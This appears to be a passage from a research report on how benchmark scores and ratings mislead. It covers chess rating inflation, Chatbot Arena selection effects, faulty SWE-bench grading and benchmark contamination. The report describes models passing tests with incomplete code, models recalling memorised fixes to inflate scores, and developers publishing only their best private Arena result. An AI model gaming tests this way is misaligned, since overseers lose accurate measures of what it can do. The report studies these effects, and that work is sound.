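To see how skill at a given rating had changed, the researchers collected more than 6,000 games from 1976–1979, 1991–1994 and 2006–2009 in which both players were rated close to the same round number, such as 2500. They excluded the first eight moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. Each group contained at least 5,000 positions.

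Regan and Macieja's paper converts the fitted values into a rating for quality of play, using the modern games to set the scale.

| Players' official rating | Quality of play, 1976–1979 | 1991–1994 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 2609 | 2609 | 2589 |
| 2500 | 2547 | 2537 | 2528 |
| 2400 | 2406 | 2406 | 2435 |
| 2300 | 2257 | 2248 | 2304 |

If ratings had inflated, players of the 1970s would have made better moves than modern players with the same rating. The 1970s players did better by about 20 points at ratings of 2500 and 2600, but modern players did better by 47 points at 2300 and 29 points at 2400. Regan and Haworth concluded that there had been little or no inflation, and possibly some deflation. They gave no confidence intervals for the comparison, so the data are consistent with a drift of 20 points in either direction. A steady inflation of 100 points over thirty years would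 be hard to reconcile with the data.

The finding surprised many chess players because high ratings had become far more common. Nobody had a 2700 rating in 1981, but forty-five players did by about 2011. Regan and colleagues distinguish two meanings of inflation. Ratings have inflated in the sense that 2700 no longer marks a contender for the world title. But the evidence suggests that 2700 still represents the same level of skill and that more people have reached it.

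### Objections to the engine's verdict

Regan and Haworth estimated that the engine, at the settings used, played at between 2650 and 2700, about the level of the best players it was used to grade. This weakens any conclusion about the very top players but matters less for the ratings in the table, which are all lower. Regan and colleagues also considered the complaint that a limited search misses the deep strategy of players like Karpov. They replied that today's elite players make fewer clear mistakes, and that the engine can detect such mistakes reliably.

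Another objection is that Karpov might have played 50 to 100 points better with modern databases and opening books. Regan and colleagues answer that they measure the quality of moves on the board, wherever the moves come from. That position is consistent, but it means the rating covers knowledge and preparation along with talent. By 2006 professionals were also training with engines. If they had learned to play moves that engines rate highly for reasons unrelated to winning, an engine would overrate them, and some inflation could go unnoticed.

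*A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*, by Haworth, Biswas and Regan, lists further weaknesses. Engines disagree about the same position and tend to make the same kinds of mistake. The models treat each move as an independent choice, although players follow plans. Simple measures such as average error also depend on how difficult the positions are, so a cautious player can look more accurate than an adventurous one.

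Results for single events are especially unstable. At the 1993 Linares tournament, Regan and colleagues rated Karpov's moves at 2569 and Garry Kasparov's at 2813. At the same tournament a year later, they rated Karpov's at 2917 and Kasparov's at 2481. Both ratings changed by more than 300 points in a year, much more than either player's skill could have. The method is therefore far better suited to large groups of games than to ranking individual champions.

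Regan and Haworth's finding that ratings were stable is compatible with Sonas's finding of deflation, because the two concern different parts of the rating pool. Regan and Haworth's comparison across decades covers masters up to 2009. Sonas found deflation mainly among players rated below 2000, and it became much worse after 2009. For players below 2200, Regan and Haworth had only the modern games they used to set their scale, so they could not detect drift there.

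The number of players with master ratings had levelled off at a little over 20,000, and the two sides explain this differently. Regan and colleagues fitted a standard population curve to the number's growth, predicted a limit of about 22,250, and took the good fit as evidence that growth in the number of players explained the figures without inflation. Sonas sees the plateau as a sign of deflation, because many young players had joined since 2010 and almost none seemed to become masters. By January 2024 the number of masters had been falling for five years, to 20,088. This kind of population curve levels off but doesn't turn down, so the later figures favour Sonas.

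The rated task is also changing. ChessBase's *FIDE General Assembly adopts resolution on shorter time controls* (2026) reports that FIDE plans to make 60 minutes per player, plus 30 seconds a move, a standard format for classical games. Players make worse moves in faster games. The sixty players in the 2013 world blitz championship, where each player has only a few minutes, had an average rating of 2611, but Haworth and colleagues found that their moves were below the standard of a 2200 player in slow games. An hour per player is much less extreme, but if everyone plays faster, the quality of moves can fall while ratings stay the same. Carlsen's drop to 2804 came from a part of a tournament called "Fast Classic".

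### Engines in a pool of their own

Volunteers also rate chess engines by having them play thousands of games against each other. The formulas are the same as for people, but engines and people don't play in the same pool. An engine rated 3400 on a volunteer list is not necessarily 600 points stronger than a person rated 2800, because someone had to choose where the engine scale begins.

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has published a rating list for chess programs since the 1980s. It originally set the level of the ratings through games against Swedish tournament players. After that, the programs mostly played each other, and their ratings drifted away from the human scale. Around 2000, the association compared the list with recent results against people and lowered every rating by 100 points. The gaps between programs stayed the same, so the predicted results of games between them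 did not change. But a plot of the top program's rating over time would have shown a sudden drop equal to several years of progress.

That check would be difficult to repeat now. Haworth and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the best engines were 300 to 400 points stronger than the best humans, and that there had been no prominent match on equal terms since December 2006. When one side wins nearly every game, the results are little help in measuring the gap, just as an item that every system solves is little help in measuring the best system.

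Draws cause a similar problem at the top of the engine lists. Two very strong engines that start from the normal position usually draw. Suppose engine A never loses to engine B, wins 10% of their games and draws the rest. A scores 55%, which corresponds to a 35-point rating lead. If B improves enough to raise the draw rate to 98%, and A wins the other 2%, the lead falls to 7 points. The rating gap depends on how often the stronger engine can turn its advantage into a win, so a large improvement in analysis may add only a few points.

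Elo ratings also have an upper limit. Regan and colleagues point out that if a player rated 2800 can draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent, that opponent scores 99% and so cannot be rated above 3600. Ratings can therefore saturate even while opponents keep improving.

Testers avoid many of the draws by starting games from unbalanced openings, with each engine playing both sides. This restores the rating gaps between engines, but the size of the gaps then depends on which openings the testers choose. If ratings on an engine list rise more slowly, or suddenly rise faster after a change of openings, that may be poor evidence of how fast the programs are improving.

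### Chess as a sign of intelligence

All these difficulties concern how well a rating measures skill at chess. Early AI researchers wanted a machine's chess playing to show much more than that skill. Claude Shannon wrote in 1950 that a machine that played skilfully would force people either to accept that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

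The inference had some basis at the time. People need memory, planning and concentration to play chess well, and those abilities help with other tasks. Newell, Shaw and Simon also designed their program to play in a human way. It examined only a few moves, chosen to serve goals such as protecting the king or controlling the centre. If such a program had reached master level, they would probably have learned something about thinking in general.

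But it played weakly, and the programs that succeeded worked differently. In the early 1970s David Slate and Larry Atkin, who wrote the leading American program, stopped having it select a few promising moves and had it search every move to a fixed depth. From then on, faster computers directly improved play. Ken Thompson, who co-created the chess machine Belle, found around 1980 that searching one ply (a move by one side) deeper added roughly 200 rating points. The rating still measured chess, but gains in it now reflected the speed and efficiency of search much more than any wider ability. In this report's terms, this was a construct change, and it came more than twenty years before a machine beat the world champion.

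In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½. It used special-purpose chips to examine about 200 million positions a second. Its score of 58% corresponds to a rating about 60 points above Kasparov's, or roughly 2850. With only six games, the standard error is about 100 points, but Deep Blue clearly belonged among the best players in the world. A rating near 2800 accurately summarized how it would do against other grandmasters.

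The same rating did not predict ability at anything else. Deep Blue could not play draughts, hold a conversation or plan a journey, and its engineers would have had to write a new program for each. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, complained in the journal *Science* that year that researchers had wasted an opportunity. He accepted the popular comparison between chess in AI and the fruit fly in genetics, but wrote that computer chess had developed as if geneticists had bred flies for races, which would have produced many fast flies and only a little science.

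In a 2012 article, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Nathan Ensmenger examined the comparison between chess and the fruit fly. Fruit flies were useful because what geneticists learned from them also applied to other organisms. Chess offered researchers clear rules, public tournaments and a rating that let them measure progress from year to year. Ensmenger argues that these advantages pushed the field towards deep search, which won games, and away from questions about how people think. The programs became excellent at chess but taught researchers relatively little about human intelligence.

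One can defend the chess programmers' work because efficient search is useful in many other fields and solving a hard problem by unexpected means is still an achievement, but neither point justifies inferring general intelligence from a chess rating. In the notation used earlier for SWE-bench, the error e may have been small all along if T stands for skill at chess. If T stands for intelligence, however, the trend line was wrong once programs could gain points by searching faster, and no correction to the rating formulas would have fixed it.

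### Ratings from votes on chatbots

The best-known descendant of Elo's system ranks chatbots. On the website Chatbot Arena, users write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, as *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes. A close relative of Elo's formula converts the votes into ratings, so a model with a 100-point lead over another would win about 64% of the votes between them. The ratings measure what visitors prefer, which can differ from accuracy, and both the visitors and their prompts change over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) showed that some companies could also test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. In its simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. If all ten versions are equally good, luck alone raises the best score by roughly 10 points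 when each has about 3,000 votes, and by 100 points when each has only about 30. With thousands of votes per version, a larger gain therefore mostly reflects real differences between versions, though the winner may just suit the site's voters rather than be a better model. The operators replied that private testing was open to all developers and that new votes after a model's release remove the effect of luck. They had already announced stricter policies in April 2025, after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from its public release.

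## How faulty grading distorted SWE-bench and its replacements

SWE-bench uses automated tests to judge whether a change to a program is correct. Software developers originally wrote those tests to check fixes to their own projects. Some of the tests reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones, so part of the trend in coding scores reflects grading errors.

### From a GitHub issue to a graded task

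Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original SWE-bench from pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review and may merge into its code. They collected about 90,000 from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests on the code with and without the fix, and kept a pull request only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

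In SWE-bench, as later in SWE-bench Verified, a system gets the issue report and the unfixed code. The developer's own tests, hidden from the system, check its fix, and typically about 50 older tests check that the change has not broken anything else. Claude 2, the best model in the 2023 paper, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

This method saves labor because nobody has to read the tasks. But the developer who wrote the tests had one fix in mind and only had to show that it worked, while SWE-bench uses the same tests to judge every other fix. In 60% of the tasks, whether the issue counts as resolved depends on a single test.

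### What Verified removed

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. It had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Each task got ratings from three developers, who scored it from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and on how likely its tests were to reject a valid solution. A single rating of 2 or more excluded the task. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. These and other faults excluded 68.3% of the tasks, and the 500 in Verified came from the rest.

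One flagged task concerned a function that ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had settled on while discussing the pull request. A system that saw only the issue report had almost no chance of producing that wording.

GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of quick tasks, which would have raised the score anyway, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. A chart that combines the two versions in one trend line would therefore show a gain of 17 points even though the model had not changed.

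The two scores also suggest that the excluded tasks were much harder to pass, though not all were impossible. The screening kept 31.7% of the tasks. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of those, they supplied 10.5 of the 16 percentage points in its original score. The other 5.5 points would then have come from the excluded tasks, which means it solved about 8% of them.

### The audit of February 2026

Eighteen months later, OpenAI examined 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

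- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution does not need.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

A task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, shows the first kind of fault. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's parts. A user reported that the tool ignored type hints, programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds, and asked for those types to appear in the diagram.

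The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the report, and the new test file begins by importing that function by name. Suppose an AI system fixes the problem in a helper function called `read_type_hint`, or inside an existing function. The diagrams come out right, but Python cannot find `get_annotation`, so the test file stops with an error before checking any diagram, and the system fails the task.

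The second kind of fault occurs in a task from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original pull request fixed three separate issues with one function. The task description mentions only one of them, but the hidden tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described issue and still failed.

### Scores above the ceiling

The audit implies a ceiling of about 84% on Verified scores. The 59.4% figure covers 82 of the 138 tasks, and a system that solves none of those 82 but all of the other 418 scores 83.6%.

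This limit is approximate because the engineers described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and o3 may have solved some of them occasionally. The audit also covered only tasks that a model often failed, so 59.4% is not the fault rate for the whole benchmark. In the 362 unaudited tasks, tests that accept incomplete work could easily go unnoticed because models pass them.

The best systems have since scored far above 84%. Vals AI, which runs the models itself, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% on its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard (2026) on 1 September, all using the same simple scaffold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports 96.0%, averaged over five trials. A score of 97.0% means 15 failures, so even if all 15 were among the 82 faulty tasks, Opus 5 passed the other 67.

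For a while, scores seemed to be levelling off below the ceiling. On the Vals AI list, OpenAI's models scored 69.0% (GPT-5), 75.8% (GPT-5.2), 78.2% (GPT-5.4) and 82.6% (GPT-5.5). Then GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost 14 points higher than GPT-5.5. Breaking the tasks down by how long human developers would need to complete them shows where the gains came from.

| Model | Under 15 minutes | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours |
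|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 65% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 81% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 95% | 98% |

GPT-5 did much worse on tasks that take people longer. Sol did about as well on long tasks as on short ones, although the last column covers only 42 tasks. If Sol had simply become more skilled, we would expect its remaining failures to be mostly on long tasks. Faulty tests could explain why they aren't, since short tasks can have bad tests too. Memorised fixes could also explain it, because a long task may be no harder than a short one for a model that has memorised the fix. OpenAI had already noticed GPT-5.2 solving 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

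### What SWE-bench Pro was meant to repair

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Deng, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) had designed it to fix three problems with earlier benchmarks: models might have seen the answers, many tasks were trivial, and task descriptions left out things that the tests required. As an example of trivial tasks, 161 of the 500 in Verified need a change of only one or two lines.

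SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. To reduce the chance that models had trained on the answers, Deng and colleagues chose public code under licences they expected AI companies to avoid, and bought private code from startups. They published 731 tasks, kept 858 similar ones secret to check for overfitting later, and built the other 276 from the startups' code. Every original fix changes at least 10 lines, and the average one changes 107 lines in four files.

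For the third problem, they rewrote the descriptions and added a list of requirements based on the hidden tests. They also gave the name of any function or class that a test expected. For the pylint task, this would have included the function name `get_annotation`.

When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternative solutions. But a list of requirements also makes a task easier, because part of an engineer's job is to work out what the software should do. They acknowledge that Pro, with its additions, tests whether a model can carry out detailed instructions more than whether it can resolve ambiguity, so repairing the grader also changed what the benchmark measures.

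### The audit of July 2026

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but part of that rise comes from different testing conditions. The 23.3% matches Deng and colleagues' run of GPT-5 at medium effort, with a limit of 50 steps and $2 per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under the same limits and 41.8% in their main results, where the best model scored 43.6%. The 80.3% is Claude Mythos 5's score, as listed by R&D World (2026). Measured from 43.6%, the rise is about 37 points instead of 57.

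OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them after examining the descriptions, the tests and models' attempts. Two separate reviews followed.

| | Agent review | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | AI agents that could run the code, then a researcher | Five software engineers per task |
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks whose tests check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

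OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation without naming a replacement. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for a single space in a piece of text, but whose hidden test expected two, so a system that followed the instructions failed.

The two reviews support each other less than their similar totals suggest. Both covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so neither shows how many of the other 445 are broken. The engineers could also read the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers found in about 39 more tasks. Such tests may be harder to spot because the reviewer has to think of a bad solution that would pass, whereas a reviewer can recognise an overly strict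 test from the good solutions that failed it.

### How each kind of fault bends a trend

Strict tests and missing requirements lower scores, and lenient tests raise them. To see how this affects a trend, suppose that in 25% of a benchmark's tasks the tests reject every solution that lacks some unstated detail, and that in another 9% they accept half of all incomplete solutions. These shares are close to those in the human review of Pro. The table shows three systems, assuming that each is equally good at every kind of task and never guesses the unstated details.

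| Tasks the system really solves | Points lost to strict tests | Points gained from lenient tests | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.5 | 3.2 | 25.7% |
| 60% | 15.0 | 1.8 | 46.8% |
| 90% | 22.5 | 0.5 | 68.0% |

Each real gain of 30 points appears as a gain of 21. Overly strict tests flatten the trend line because stronger systems submit more correct solutions that can be wrongly rejected. Overly lenient tests also flatten it, because weaker systems submit more incomplete solutions that can be wrongly accepted.

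Both effects can reverse. Models trained to pass tests may get better at producing incomplete solutions that pass, and lenient tests will then make the line too steep. Strict tests also make it too steep once systems start to supply the unstated details. If the system in the last row began to pass 90% of the strict tasks as well, its score would jump from 68% to 90% without the system getting any better at resolving issues. The sudden rise on Verified from 82.6% to 96.2% fits this pattern, but a real improvement could produce the same jump.

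### How a model can score 80% when 30% of tasks are broken

Mythos 5's score of 80.3% on Pro's public tasks means about 587 passes and 144 failures. If 249 of those tasks are broken, as the engineers found, Mythos 5 must have passed at least 105 broken ones.

Some of those passes are easy to explain, because the main fault in about 69 of the broken tasks is that the tests check too little, which makes the tasks easier to pass. The other 180 have faults that tend to lower scores. If no model could pass those 180, the highest possible score would be 75%, or 77% by the agents' count. Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 36 of them, even if it passed every other task. If it passed 90% of the other tasks, it must have passed about half of the 180.

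Models can therefore still pass some "broken" tasks. A strict test rejects many correct solutions, but it accepts any that match the original fix closely enough. A model that studies the surrounding code and follows the project's naming conventions will match more often, which is a useful skill in real software work. A model that memorised the fix, or found it in the project's history, will also match, even without that skill.

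A test that contradicts the instructions gives a better clue to whether a model already had the answer. If the instructions ask for one space and the test requires two, a model that prints two has probably got the answer from somewhere else, unless it copied the habit from nearby code. Separate scores for the sound and the broken tasks would also help, because a model that relies on skill alone should do clearly worse on the broken ones.

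These faults also make it hard to rank the leading models. On Pro, Opus 5 scored 79.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 64.6%, according to Anthropic. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks that its makers wrote from scratch, Sol leads 72.7% to 68.8%. That lead is small for so few tasks, but Opus 5's advantage of almost 15 points has disappeared. The two benchmarks also contain different tasks, so faulty grading may be only part of the reason. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in mid-June.

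### What maintainers thought of the passing solutions

OpenAI's audit of Verified started from tasks that a model often failed, so it was a poor way to find tests that are too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) started from solutions that had passed. In that study, four maintainers reviewed code changes without knowing who or what had written them.

The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and covered 95 Verified tasks from the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects. METR counted changes that failed the hidden tests as rejected, and the maintainers reviewed the rest. For each change they reviewed, the maintainers decided whether to accept it or ask for more work, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to acceptable.

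Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for maintainers accepting only 68% of the human-written ones. Maintainers often disagree about finishing touches, so METR also tried a lower bar, counting a change as a pass if maintainers judged it more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this bar. The models still scored only about half as high as they did with the automated grader, so strictness about finishing touches does not explain the gap.

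The reasons for rejection changed from one model to the next:

- **Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet:** The maintainers accepted many more changes, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue.
- **Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4:** The number of changes that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the share that maintainers accepted hardly moved. Many solutions that would once have failed the tests now passed but were badly written.
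- **Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5:** Most of the improvement was in code quality, and the number that passed the tests rose only from 60 to 63.

GPT-5 had 61 passing changes, almost the same as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was much worse than the Claude models'. The automated score therefore did not capture quality improvements between some models and overstated progress between others. This may be why METR found only weak evidence about the overall slope.

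Only some of the rejections point to faulty tests. The tests checked too little if a change passes without fixing the issue. When a change fixes the issue but the code is badly written, the tests worked as intended, and the mistake is reading the score as the share of changes that a project would merge.

METR also looked for correct changes that the tests had rejected. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid solutions for only one issue. This can be consistent with OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of the tasks it audited were faulty, because the two studies examined different things. OpenAI examined whether a task's tests would reject correct solutions, and chose tasks where such faults were likely. METR examined whether particular failed changes were valid, and a change can be wrong even if its test is unfair. METR's sample was also small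 and not random. Even if it had been random, the true share of issues with wrongly rejected solutions could be as high as 19%.

The newest model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, scores 70.0% on the Vals AI list, so the study's results may not apply to models that score 97%. METR also expects that better prompts could fix many of the quality problems.

Newer benchmarks have begun to grade code quality directly. FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, has 150 tasks written by maintainers. It combines hidden tests with a code quality checklist, part of which is judged by an AI model. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored 53.4% on FrontierCode's main set, far below its 96.0% on Verified. Opus 5 did worse when it spent more effort, because it lost points for making improvements that nobody had asked for. A short instruction to stay within the task recovered most of the loss, so this grader, too,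 had been penalising the model for breaking a rule that was not in the prompt.

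## How contamination inflates coding scores

Overly strict tests still accept a copy of the original fix, so knowledge of the answers can lift scores on exactly those tasks that a skilled programmer would fail. It can reach a score by four routes:

- The training data contains the test's answers word for word. SWE-bench is especially open to this, because its issues, fixes and tests are public on GitHub, and many models train on code from GitHub.
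- The training data contains the items or answers in other words. Developers often delete training text that matches a benchmark, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites research showing that paraphrases get past such filters.
- The developer trains the model on other tasks of the same form. The model never sees the test's own items, so this isn't contamination in the strict sense, but it can raise the score in a similar way.
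- The model finds the answer during the test, for instance on the web or in the project's commit history, the record of every change to its code.

Some developers now look for paraphrases as well as exact copies. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 new training tasks with 3,251 test items, searching for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. A check like this covers the tasks a developer adds, but not the web text the model first learned from.

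### What exposure does to a trend

Let p be the share of items that a model can solve by skill, and s the share whose answers it recalls. If the recalled items are as hard as the rest, and the model always passes them, then

score = s + (1 − s)p

The table follows a model series for three years, first with exposure that grows and then with exposure that stays at 20%.

| True ability | Growing exposure | Score | Constant exposure | Score |
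|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 55% | 10% | 59.5% | 20% | 64% |
| 60% | 20% | 68% | 20% | 68% |

Ability rises by 10 points in both cases. With growing exposure, the score rises by 18 points, so the trend line is much too steep. With constant exposure, it rises by only 8, so the line is too high but also too flat. This is because recall adds s(1 − p) to the score, where s is the share of items recalled and p is the share models can solve without recall, and that amount shrinks as p rises. Evidence that models have seen a test therefore doesn't show that its trend exaggerates progress, which happens only if exposure has grown.

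The assumption about difficulty also affects the estimate. If a model with a true ability of 60% recalls a fifth of the items, the formula gives an inflation of 8 points. But the inflation would be zero if the model recalled only items it could have solved anyway, and 20 points if it recalled only items it couldn't have solved.

### Splitting tasks by date

HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the standard coding test before SWE-bench. It has 164 short Python problems, and in each one the model writes a function from a description. The problems have been public since the test's release, so a high score from a later model could reflect skill, memorization or both.

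*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and recorded when each problem was released. A model can't have trained on a problem released after its training data ended, so a sharp drop in its score around that date suggests that it had trained on the earlier ones. On problems from the contest site LeetCode, DeepSeek's score fell sharply for those released after August 2023, GPT-4o's for those after October 2023, and Codestral's for those after January 2024.

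Harder problems probably don't explain a drop like this, because they would lower every model's score from the same date, and these three models' scores fell at different times. GPT-4o's drop coincided with the stated end of its training data. The mix of difficulty labels also hardly changed. Across all the contest sites, 22% of problems from before September 2023 were labelled hard, compared with 25% of later problems.

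The evidence is weaker for any single month. LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, so a monthly score near 50% has a standard error of about 12 points.

Jain and colleagues also compared scores on the two tests. Some models did well on both, while others, mostly open models with extra fine-tuning, did well only on HumanEval. The researchers suspect that the second group overfitted to HumanEval, but the comparison can't show whether those models had memorised its items or practised on similar short exercises.

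A date split makes it harder to draw a trend line, because each new model needs newer problems, so successive points come from different items. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) worked around this in mathematics by testing whether models released after the AIME 2025 competition did better on its problems than their scores on the older MATH-500 test would predict. Across 90 models, the later ones did slightly better, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.15). The result doesn't rule out a modest effect, and any memorization of MATH-500 could hide one.

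### Writing new copies of old items

If researchers can write new items that are just as hard as the old ones, they don't need to know when a model's training data ended. The clearest example is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 arithmetic problems modelled on GSM8K's school-level word problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built it for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, following the example of the ImageNet replication.

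Human annotators wrote the problems without help from language models. Each saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a set number of steps. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded problems where the two answers differed. They also selected problems so that the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's, because models find large numbers harder.

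Three checks suggest that the match was good:

- Annotators who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.
- Two older models that had not trained on GSM8K scored about the same on both.

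The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on them, while the leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. On tests of this size, a gap of less than about 3 points for a single model could be due to chance, so a consistent pattern across a family is stronger evidence than one model's result.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether memorization caused the gaps by measuring how likely each model was to generate GSM8K's problems word for word. Models that were more likely to do so tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was loose (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). Other causes, such as training on close variants of the problems, probably contributed.

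Even the models with large gaps could do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. By the exposure formula, it would have to recall at least 12% of GSM8K's items to produce that gap. Mistral Large, the strongest model in its family, was the only one without a gap, probably because it could solve the problems whether or not it had seen them. It seems unlikely that the company kept the test out of that model's training data alone.

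New copies of SWE-bench are much harder to make because each item involves a real project with years of history. Testing models on new copies also can't detect training on the same kind of task, because that training raises scores on the copies just as much.

### Asking models what they remember

Memory probes test directly whether a model has memorized a benchmark item. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's description, original fix and tests, and 15 turns to draw out what the other model remembered. GPT-5 could change its questions or supply the opening words of the answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information had appeared. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.

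All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, and no model produced a complete fix there. OpenAI published examples but did not report the share of tasks each model had memorized.

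The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are more direct evidence that memory changed results. In one of them, a Django task, the hidden tests require a setting called `edit_only` that isn't in the task description. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced such a setting in about version 4.1. These 31 successes added at most 6.2 points to the model's score on the 500 tasks through memory, but memory may have helped on easier tasks as well.

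Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) used a simpler probe in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*. They gave ten models only a project's name and the issue report, without the code or a list of files, and asked which file contained the fault. The table gives o3's results and the average of all ten models.

| Source of the issues | o3 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 67% |
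| Rest of SWE-bench (sample) | 69% | 64% |
| Mostly newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular projects | 55% | 50% |

Some issue reports mention the file, but o3 still scored 70% on the SWE-bench Verified issues that don't mention it. Liang and colleagues infer that models have memorized particular tasks and have also learned SWE-bench's 12 projects unusually well. The averages support memorization of tasks better than unusual knowledge of the projects, since models did no better on newer issues from those projects than on issues from other projects.

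The high scores on Verified have other explanations. OpenAI screened the benchmark's tasks for clear descriptions, which probably makes the faulty file easier to guess. A bug report about scikit-learn's `linear_model.RidgeClassifierCV` also points a regular user of the library to the right folder. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) reports that hiding the real file paths lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy at finding the faulty file on SWE-bench Lite from 62% to 42%. Real paths help a model whether it remembers them or just reads the names in them.

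In another experiment, Liang and colleagues gave models the code just before each change and asked them to continue it. The share of Verified tasks for which a model reproduced at least one part of the fix exactly ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. Among Claude models, it rose from 12.1% for the oldest to 31.6% for the newest and largest. Growing exposure to the tasks would produce such a rise, but a model that is better at programming will also match more short fixes by chance, and the researchers did not repeat this experiment on newer tasks.

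The test in which models rewrote whole functions did include newer tasks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 15% of the five-token sequences in its answers matched the original code on Verified, compared with 10% on newer tasks. For Claude 4 Opus, the figures were 35% and 18%. The gap widened from 5 points to 17, so greater skill at writing typical code is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### How many points recall is worth

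A model may remember a fix it could have worked out anyway, so the share of tasks it recalls is a poor guide to how much its score is inflated. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured both recall and inflation on SWE-bench Verified. To measure recall, human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and noted when it supplied details they had not yet given. Every model they tested recalled something specific about more than 65% of the tasks, and parts of the fix or the tests for more than 18%.

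The researchers disguised the projects to estimate the effect on scores. They used software to rename files, functions and classes consistently, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issue, reordered the code and rewrote the code near the fault without changing its behavior. They still used the original tests to grade the result.

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
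|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |

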